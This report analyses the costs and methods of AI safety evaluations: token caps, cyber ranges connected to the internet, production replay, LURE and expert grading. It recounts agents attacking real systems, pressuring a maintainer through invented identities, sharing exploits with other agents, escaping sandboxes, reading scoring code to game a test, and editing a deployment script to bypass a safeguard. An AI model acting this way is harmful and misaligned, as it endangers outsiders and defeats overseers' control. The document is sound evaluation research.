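An agent's attempt ends when the agent finishes, gives up or reaches a cap on tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* examines how much the cap affects the score. On the institute's narrow cyber tasks, success rates kept rising as the cap increased, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the cap was at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with a cap below 30 million.

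Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared 78 of its own tasks with 211 software tasks from METR, an independent evaluation group. The fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task followed a power law,

tokens needed ∝ (human working time)ᵇ, with *b* between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A 20-hour task should therefore need 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, though individual tasks vary widely around the trend. A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure at the cap may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens. Splitting the token budget across several attempts does not solve this. Fifty million tokens allow five attempts of 10 million each, but on AISI's evidence none would complete The Last Ones.

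AISI gives these budgets in tokens. The dollar costs below assume an average price of $1 per million tokens, because most tokens in a long run are cached text that the model rereads.

| Tokens per attempt | Assumed cost | What AISI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $2.50 | The best models complete cyber tasks of about 2 human hours 80% of the time |
| 10 million | $10 | About 8% of narrow cyber tasks need at least this much |
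| 30 million | $30 | The smallest budget on which a model completed The Last Ones |
| 50 million | $50 | The best models complete cyber tasks of about 14 human hours 80% of the time |
| 1 billion | $1,000 | A model used up to this much to rebuild a program that would take an engineer weeks |

A low token cap also makes models' progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend in task length is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which scores stop rising, and to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

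At the assumed price and a budget of 30 million tokens per run, the 3,000 clean runs needed for a bound of 0.1% would cost $90,000 in tokens, which a large developer could afford. With a billion tokens per run, they would cost $3 million.

A low cap may also hide misbehaviour. Anthropic reports that the runs in which Claude models attacked real systems during its tests involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Agents tend to look for forbidden routes after the permitted ones have failed, and a run that stops after an hour may end before they do.

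### Connecting a range to the real internet

A cyber range on its own lacks most of what a human attacker would use, including software downloads, documentation and search engines. Nobody can copy the whole internet, but connecting a sandbox to it costs almost nothing. AISI deliberately did this in July 2026 because it wanted to measure what models could do with a human attacker's resources, and because the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Evaluators commonly made both choices at the time.

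The exercise compared a new range with an existing one in 122 runs using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being alert.

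Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 combined runs, though by the rule of three their true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

These runs were not independent, however. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Evaluators can't reset the live internet between runs as they can a replica. The rate of 9 in 43 runs is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this from a clean start.

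Anthropic later measured the behaviour under more controlled conditions by restarting the model from one point in the transcript. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% figure applies only to runs that reach that point, and most might never reach it.

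Faults in the test contributed to the incident. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended task. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to complete the task. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed the instruction.

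### Costs that fall on other people

Live access is cheap for the evaluator partly because other people bear some of the risk. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes how a student at the University of Texas at Dallas noticed the malicious code and warned the project's maintainer. The agent argued with him from two accounts, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in his own sandbox and confirmed that it was malicious. He did not know he was arguing with an AI agent, and nobody had asked him to take part in a test.

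Responding to the incident also took the evaluator a good deal of work. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of the first alert and disabled internal access to its most capable models. It then reviewed every run, contacted the people affected, and worked with GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the institute also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests.

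AISI does not report the total cost, but it can be roughly estimated. If ten people had worked on the test for nine weeks at $3,000 a week each, their time would have cost $270,000, or about $2,200 for each of the 122 runs. The tokens for one run might cost $30 to $100. On these assumptions, staff time cost far more than tokens, even though the environment itself was free.

### The review of 141,006 runs

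Other evaluators had connected agents to the internet without knowing it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

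All three took place in or around environments supplied by Irregular, a contractor that builds cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the environment to Claude as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected, and neither noticed. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its production data. In another test, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed during the hour or so it was available.

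Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusions. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so some evidence had been in stored transcripts for about three months.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This is not a rate of misconduct, because Anthropic does not state how many of the runs had an internet connection. The figure is more useful for showing how hard such cases are to find. A random sample of 1% of the transcripts would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six runs, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

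The full review missed a fourth incident because the model used to search the records overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the incident in August while gathering material for METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

### When models take the real internet for a simulation

Even with access to the real internet, the models mistook real systems for part of an exercise. Mythos 5 decided that its surroundings were staged because it did not recognise the issuers of some genuine security certificates and because the systems gave the year as 2026. An internal research model spent much of its run checking whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real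 company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic at first considered this mostly an operational failure, because it had told the models that they had no internet access. By September it had concluded that the models also tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers tested Mythos 5 again with stronger signs that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

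A live connection therefore makes the environment real but does not ensure that the model treats it as real. A prompt that calls everything a simulation can outweigh a great deal of evidence to the contrary, and the computers that run the test may also reveal that it is a test. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside a sandbox on its research platform had worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite countermeasures.

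### What isolation and supervision cost

Both organisations stopped testing while they repaired their systems. AISI halted the tests related to the incident on 28 July and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October, about nine weeks later, that the institute could resume most of its work. Several AISI teams worked on the repairs, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Besides any financial cost, a pause like this may leave new models without the tests that would show how dangerous they are.

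Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and had resumed both internal and external ones by the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In April, before it knew of the incidents, the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

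The new controls differ widely in cost. AISI's cyber ranges used to have internet access by default. Staff must now justify it for each test, and AISI is building finer controls over which addresses an agent can reach. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to keep tests offline by default and to check the connection before each one. It also asks that, before a set of runs, they confirm that the task has a solution and have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision. These checks take skilled people's time, but evaluators can spread much of it over hundreds or thousands of runs.

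Changing the prompt takes the least work. Anthropic wants evaluators to tell the model which systems are in scope, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which becomes false if the sandbox fails. The instruction would still apply. However, a test with stated limits doesn't show whether the model would respect limits nobody mentioned. To test that, evaluators need a second version without the instruction, run in a range isolated from the internet.

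The cost of supervision is harder to estimate. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, after the agent had acted. AISI is now introducing monitors that watch a test as it runs and can block an action. The computing need not be expensive. In a run of 200 equal steps, a monitor that reads each step once processes about 1% as much text as the agent, which rereads the whole run so far at every step. But such a monitor has little context, and people still have to deal with its alarms.

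Monitors can also be misled. In Anthropic's later tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A monitor that checks which addresses an agent contacts does not depend on the agent's reasoning.

OpenAI's experience suggests that partial access, which evaluators might use to save money, is hard to secure even when agents can reach only a few approved services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the Hugging Face breach the company kept a small number of connections for purposes such as logging. It then used a vast amount of computing power to have agents look for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every one of these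 services. In September a model in training still got out and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and later resumed it with no internet access.

### Reproducing the Hugging Face incident

If live access is this expensive, it matters whether a closed, synthetic test could have revealed the same behaviour. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, tried to find out by rebuilding the OpenAI incident in small offline environments and running publicly available models in them. They divided the incident into four steps:

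- an agent with an impossible task misuses a shared internal server
- an agent leaves a message there asking other agents for help
- an agent posts a way around the security controls for others to use
- an agent uses what it finds there to reach an outside system and fetch the answers.

The researchers ran each model 64 times on most steps, used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and read many of the transcripts themselves. The first and last steps were easy to reproduce. GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, tried to misuse the server in all 64 runs of the first step. It expressed reservations about hacking in only two of them and went ahead both times. However, it expressed concern about making up data in 47 runs, so a test for fabricated results alone might have given it a good score.

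Requests for help were much rarer, but telling the model in one line of the prompt that it had been trained to collaborate with other agents made them far more common. Exploit sharing depended on how much a model considered other agents. GLM 5.2 reasoned about them in 2% of runs, and its successor, GLM 5.3, did so in 92%.

The agents often suspected they were in a test or that the task was artificial, but they still tried to cheat close to 100% of the time. They usually thought the test was about honesty, and would check whether they invented an answer to an impossible task. Some thought it measured their capabilities, which may have encouraged them to try more extreme methods. They rarely suspected a test of alignment, which is the suspicion most likely to make them behave better. A model's belief about the purpose of a test therefore matters more here than whether it notices the test. Recognising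 a well-known public benchmark did not stop OpenAI's own agents during the real incident either.

This is good evidence that cheap tests can reveal some serious failures, at least where models don't treat the behaviour as the thing being tested. It is weaker evidence about how often those failures occur. The rebuilt environments were simpler than OpenAI's, so the agents had fewer distractions from the forbidden route, and scripts played the other agents. Slocum and colleagues knew exactly what they were looking for but still found the work highly labour-intensive. They note that standard alignment tests do not check for most of these behaviours.

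To reduce the labour, they gave an auditor built on Petri a general description of each behaviour and let it invent the scenarios. It produced all four, but the request for help took far more attempts than the rest and accounted for most of the cost. If each audit produces a behaviour with probability *p*, the number of audits needed for an 80% chance of seeing it at least once is

*n* = ln(0.2) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 1.6/*p*.

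A behaviour that appears in 1% of audits would take about 160 audits to find, or roughly $160 at a dollar each. Slocum and colleagues then added a model that reviewed each batch of audits and suggested ideas for the next, which cut the computing needed for the rarest step by a factor of 2.2. At these prices, computing is a minor obstacle for an evaluator who already has a description of the behaviour. Writing that description before an incident is harder, and the study did not attempt it.

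Anthropic had the same difficulty. Before the summer, it had never tested a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. It has since built one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how much the 30% matters, because those two models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

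Offline tests also need protection if they run real software. In the second step of the reproduction, some agents found a weakness in the commercial sandbox service that hosted the test, downloaded its source code and read how the scoring worked. They concluded that asking other agents for help would raise their score, and changed their behaviour accordingly. Slocum and colleagues had to exclude those runs.

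## Replaying production traffic before release

Slocum and colleagues knew which behaviours to look for because an incident had already exposed them. Before a release, a developer has no such incident, but it has records of what people ask its current model to do. In a *production replay*, the developer gives a new model the opening of real past conversations and studies what it does next. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of the method, which the company calls deployment simulation. The method supplies very large numbers of realistic tests that nobody has to write.

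### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a ChatGPT user has pasted in two loan offers and asks which is cheaper over ten years. OpenAI would use the conversation like this:

1. The company picks user messages at random from recent traffic. If it picks the loan question, it keeps the conversation up to that point and discards the old model's answer and everything after it.
2. The new model writes its own answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
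3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Researchers fix a grading prompt for each known kind of misbehaviour, including any that the audit has found, and a judge model applies it. If the judge flags 20 answers in 200,000, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.
5. After the release, the same judge scores real conversations with the new model, which shows how good the forecast was.

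Given the loan question, the new model might type the calculation into its web browser and act as if it had done a search. OpenAI calls this *calculator hacking*. It appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Looking back, they found that the audit would have caught it before release. A search of the old records alone would have missed it, because the earlier model did not behave this way. But the behaviour was fairly common, so this result is only weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer ones.

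No user sees the new model's answers in a replay, so they can't harm users as they could in a live trial. But the conversation ends after the new answer, so replay can't show how a user would react or how the model would then respond. Early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Live use can still reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways the existing pre-release tests had not captured, and the company paused access to it. Old traffic probably contains few tasks that only a more persistent model would be given. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a model to search real conversations for failures that appear only after release, with users' responses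 as clues.

### Whether the model can tell

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 respond again to its own past traffic. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then read transcripts one at a time and classified each as real use or a test. Other monitors checked the model's reasoning for any reasoning about oversight and for statements that it was being tested for alignment.

| GPT-5.2 transcripts | Classified as a test | States that it is being tested for alignment | Reasons about oversight |
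|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Capability tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.1% |

The detector's reasoning suggests that it recognized the traditional tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

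Replay comes closer to real use than any other method described so far, but the comparison favoured it in two ways. The detector did not see a real transcript alongside the replayed one, so differences were harder to spot. GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations it had begun itself. In an actual forecast, an older model would have written the earlier replies, and the new model might detect that their style differs from its own.

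### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and false claims of having finished a task.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with the difficult prompts that OpenAI already used for its system cards, which are also real prompts but were chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered the nine kinds of disallowed content for which difficult prompts exist. In 13 cases, the rate for one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the difficult prompts correctly predicted 7.

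Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times, a much smaller lead. A test that every model passes has a real weakness, but replay's three correct predictions on extremism may be partly luck. It forecast rates of around one per 100,000, or about two flagged answers in a sample of 200,000.

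Replay also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from excellent to badly wrong:

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
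|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, which an evaluator relying on the previous release would have missed. But it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. An estimate that assumed GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of about three.

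Over all 20 behaviours, replay was no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the last release. It came closer on 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse. Rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 behaviours, and replay was closer on 8 of these. It was closer on only 3 of the other 9. Replay is still useful because a developer most needs a warning when behaviour changes, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change. An evaluator could reasonably start from the last release's rates and investigate when replay predicts a large change.

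The researchers registered their forecasts publicly, and their revisions show how much the result depends on details. The first forecasts, filed before GPT-5.4's release, beat the difficult prompts on seven of nine behaviours, a lead that could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.13). The team then improved the replay software and filed new forecasts after the release, but before anyone had looked at the outcomes. These beat the difficult prompts on eight of nine (*p* = 0.006). The team later found a mistake that had handicapped the difficult prompts, and correcting it reduced the lead to six of nine (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say that this last result should not count as confirmatory.

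To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay environment. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product, a problem they have since corrected.

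Changes like this make the fifth step hard to carry out. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software too much. Repeating the same-model check with GPT-5.5 gave a median error of 1.5 times, and several of the errors were too large to be due to chance. To be able to check its forecasts, a developer has to keep the old measuring software running while it builds the next version.

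The conversations also go out of date. Rates typically varied more within a release than between successive releases, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent traffic. New traffic arrives every day, so replay remains useful, unlike a replica whose tasks have leaked. But because the company replays only conversations that users have allowed it to use for improving its models, it has to keep the sample out of the new model's training data.

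### Rebuilding the surroundings of an agent's work

Replaying a chat reply often requires only the conversation, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and online services, all of which may have changed by the time of the replay. Recreating their original state exactly is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

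OpenAI therefore uses a tool simulator, a model that produces the result a tool call would have returned. DISH works in a similar way, but its auditor has to make up most of the results. Williams and colleagues gave their simulator four aids:

- The simulator can read the original session. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same result, including any temporary failure. Such failures matter because they often provoke misbehaviour.
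- A container holds the code as it stood at the time, including files that the user had not yet saved to the project's history. The simulator can run commands there and return the real output.
- A database of tool calls and results from other sessions shows what the output of each tool normally looks like.
- Read-only access to online services lets the simulator look up what a request would probably have returned.

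The team tested the simulator on a collection of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of sessions that GPT-5.4 had carried out, and a GPT-5.4 judge tried to pick the real ending from each pair. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid that the team tested helped by itself, and combining them increased the gains.

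That is far above the win rates of under 20% that DISH achieved on some models when it recreated coding sessions. The two figures come from different judges and procedures, but a simulator that can consult the original session has an advantage. The advantage shrinks when the new model acts differently from the old one. For instance, a model may start searching for passwords when the old one didn't. A safety evaluator would be interested in what happens next, but the simulator has no record of it and has to rely on the other aids or make up a response.

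The best evidence that replay works for agents comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. Replay predicted that seriously unwanted actions would be more common with this model than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's internal use. However, some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol that employees were already using, so the prediction was not based purely on an older model's traffic.

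OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later replay, in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redid the last turn of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard blocked the deployment, so Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception.

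The drop from 73 to 34 is a 53% reduction, but the counts are small. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would be about 30% to 69%. Even with more than 50,000 realistic tasks per model, the evaluator can estimate only roughly how much safer the new model is.

Astra also voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often. It did so in its reasoning in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion, the reduction in serious flags was still about 57%. Voiced suspicion is therefore less likely to explain Astra's better result, though unvoiced suspicion still could. OpenAI considers the simulator's win rate, 42.6% in this replay, a better guide to realism than the comparison with the original sessions, which came from a mixture of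 models.

Part of the rise may come from the model rather than the replay, since nobody has reported how often Astra voices suspicion in real work of the same kind. Still, the near-perfect match for GPT-5.2 in chat does not carry over to newer models working as agents. The trend seems to be continuing, since OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra in its next system card, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

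### Known and unpublished costs

OpenAI describes the expense as a one-time investment in infrastructure, after which the company reuses conversations and grading prompts. It argues that coverage then depends on computing rather than the labour of writing new tests. It has not published what the infrastructure, the computing or the privacy work costs.

The computing for chat can be estimated with invented prices. Suppose that a new answer costs 2 cents and one verdict from a judge costs 1 cent. Each of the 20 behaviours has its own grading prompt, so if the judge applies them one at a time,

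cost per conversation = $0.02 + 20 × $0.01 = $0.22.

Replaying 200,000 conversations would cost $44,000, of which $40,000 would pay for grading. Grading the same number of real conversations after release would cost another $40,000. Grading is therefore the first place to look for savings. One cheap screening call per answer could pass only suspicious answers to the full set of graders, though it might miss some real problems.

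Agent sessions cost more to replay. Astra and Sol together made 108,436 attempts. At $1.84 each, the average for a run on the Princeton leaderboard, these would cost about $200,000, excluding the tool simulator and the monitor. The actual cost could be very different, because each attempt covers only the last turn but may include many tool calls.

Developers have to plan to save code snapshots as sessions happen, because they can't recreate them later. OpenAI could replay only sessions for which it could recover the files as they stood at the time. Storing snapshots takes space and means keeping copies of any secrets in the code. The read-only connections need similar care. The new model never uses them directly, but the simulator answers its requests with information from real services and may run the model's commands in the container.

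The company gives up some coverage to protect privacy. It removes account identifiers and personal details automatically and reports only totals. For the ChatGPT study, it also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees' own chats, traffic from other companies' software and, for technical reasons, every conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore describe consumer chat much better than work at a law firm or a hospital. Outsiders cannot repeat the study because only the developer has the conversations.

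### A public substitute

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024 with people who received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models and compared the resulting rates of misbehavior with the real rates. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

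That is a respectable result for free data that is two to three years old. But in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that, in an analysis with two more models, the errors for the six behaviours most connected with agents' work were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains hardly any such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

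Outside evaluators also lack the models' private reasoning, which OpenAI's judge normally reads. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because the final answer alone seldom shows that the model had doubts.

WildChat does let outsiders compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four developers and had one judge check each answer for anything misaligned. This would cost about $4,500 at the invented prices above. Eleven of the models had also been audited with Petri, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

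That agreement could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as inventing facts or agreeing too readily. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. The second seems more likely, because little in WildChat would tempt a model into serious misbehavior. If so, the agreement is poor evidence that replay can replace a sabotage test.

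### Failures too rare to appear

Random traffic contains rare events only at their natural rate. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, an evaluator needs about 3/*p* conversations, where *p* is the failure's rate (the rule of three). A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations therefore needs a sample of about 30 million, which would cost $6.6 million at 22 cents a conversation. A sample of one million would have a 9.5% chance of containing the failure. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about ten times daily.

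A single appearance may also go unnoticed. In their search for new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would catch any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample but might miss rarer ones. To be nearly certain of ten appearances, an evaluator needs a sample large enough to expect about 20, which for this failure means 200 million conversations. And if the judge wrongly flags one answer in 100,000, a sample of 30 million will produce 300 false alarms and about three real cases.

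OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it still uses adversarial tests for those cases. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong and correcting the estimate for the skew.

Ivanov's LURE method adds a test prompt to the end of a real agent's recorded work, so evaluators can test situations that rarely occur in production. He found that models could not distinguish the results from production data. However, the added prompt must plausibly continue the work, which is harder to arrange for a high-stakes temptation than for a routine request.

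LURE measures how often a model misbehaves when it has the occasion to, so it can't replace a forecast of how often the model will misbehave in use. But combined with a count of how often such occasions arise in real traffic, it can make a very rare failure practical to study. Suppose the occasion arises in one session in 50,000 and the model misbehaves in one in 200 of those sessions. The failure then occurs once in 10 million sessions. A random replay would need 30 million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it, while LURE would need about 600 tests, provided that the model treats them as real and somebody has thought of the occasion in advance.

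## Human baselines, expert grading and transcript reading

Production replay and LURE supply tests without anyone having to write each one, but people still have to work out what the results mean. Experts attempt tasks themselves so that evaluators can compare a model's score with a human one. Experts also grade finished work that no program can mark reliably, and reviewers read transcripts to find out whether an apparent failure is real. The hours depend on different things in each case:

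| Human work | Hours grow with | Needed again for a new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting tasks | tasks × attempts per task | Usually not |
| Grading results | tasks × runs × graders per run | Yes |
| Reading transcripts | runs × share selected × time per transcript | Yes |

### Experts attempting the tasks

METR's RE-Bench tests whether agents can do AI research. In each of its seven environments, a person or an agent tries to improve a machine-learning result within a time limit. METR collected 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours, for a total of at most 568 hours. In a July 2026 post, METR prices similar work at $150 an hour. At that rate, the attempts would cost at most $85,200, or about $12,200 per environment, excluding recruitment and computing.

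The long attempts were useful because agents did better than people under short time limits but worse under long ones. Attempts of an hour or two would have shown only the agents' lead.

METR's later collection, HCAST, is broader. *Think Fast* (2026), which uses the public part of HCAST, reports that the full collection has 189 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The people who attempted them worked in the same environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR recorded their screens and voices to allow checks for cheating.

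*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) started from about 460 of these attempts and kept 286. The rest had failed, had problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools, or belonged to tasks outside the paper's selection. If the attempts averaged three hours at $150 an hour, all 460 would have cost about $207,000. METR used estimates for tasks where nobody succeeded.

Human baselines are more expensive for longer tasks. METR says that most benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline, or only one at 8 or 40 hours. Ten attempts at a task that takes a month of full-time work (160 hours) would cost $240,000.

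METR therefore tried a cheaper method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It interviewed two prolific contributors and had a judge model estimate the effort behind past entries. Both sources gave estimates of about 16 hours of work, or $2,400, for each 1% gain in speed. METR calls these estimates highly uncertain. It also still had to check the AI models' results. When it reran the programs that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had produced, it found that their apparent gains were noise.

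Human baselines also become less useful as models improve. In a review of ways to score agents, METR points out that the budget at which people overtake an agent doesn't exist if the agent outperforms them at every budget. The ratio of human to agent cost for the same score would still work.

Some studies need new human attempts for every model, because people use the model while they work. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise with two groups of 16 participants, one working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other on rare earths. Each participant had 16 hours, so the exercise took up to 512 hours in total, nearly as much as RE-Bench. Little of that work can be reused for the next model. Experts then had to grade the reports.

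A test for misbehaviour usually needs far fewer human attempts. One successful attempt shows that the task can be solved honestly, and may expose faults like the misleading prompt in AISI's cyber test.

### Experts grading finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office work, contains 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

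Doing one of the 220 tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages. That makes about $79,000 for the whole set, which serves as the baseline for every model. Grading a comparison took 109 minutes and cost $86. Each model did each task three times and three experts graded each result, so

220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons per model.

At the average time and price, these would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000 per model, more than twice the cost of the baseline. The true figure may be lower, because the 109 minutes are for an expert's first look at a task and one sitting could cover several models. But median wages probably understate what such experienced people charge.

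The paper estimates that GPT-5 produced its results 474 times more cheaply than the professionals, which implies about 76 cents a task. Grading one of GPT-5's results therefore cost more than 100 times as much as producing it.

Even with this effort, two experts who graded the same work agreed only 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one of them calls a tie. When further experts reviewed the cases that GPT-5 had lost, they judged the model's work better after all in about 23% of their ratings. They rated roughly 3% of the losses catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. A safety evaluator would care most about these losses, which can't be identified from a win rate alone.

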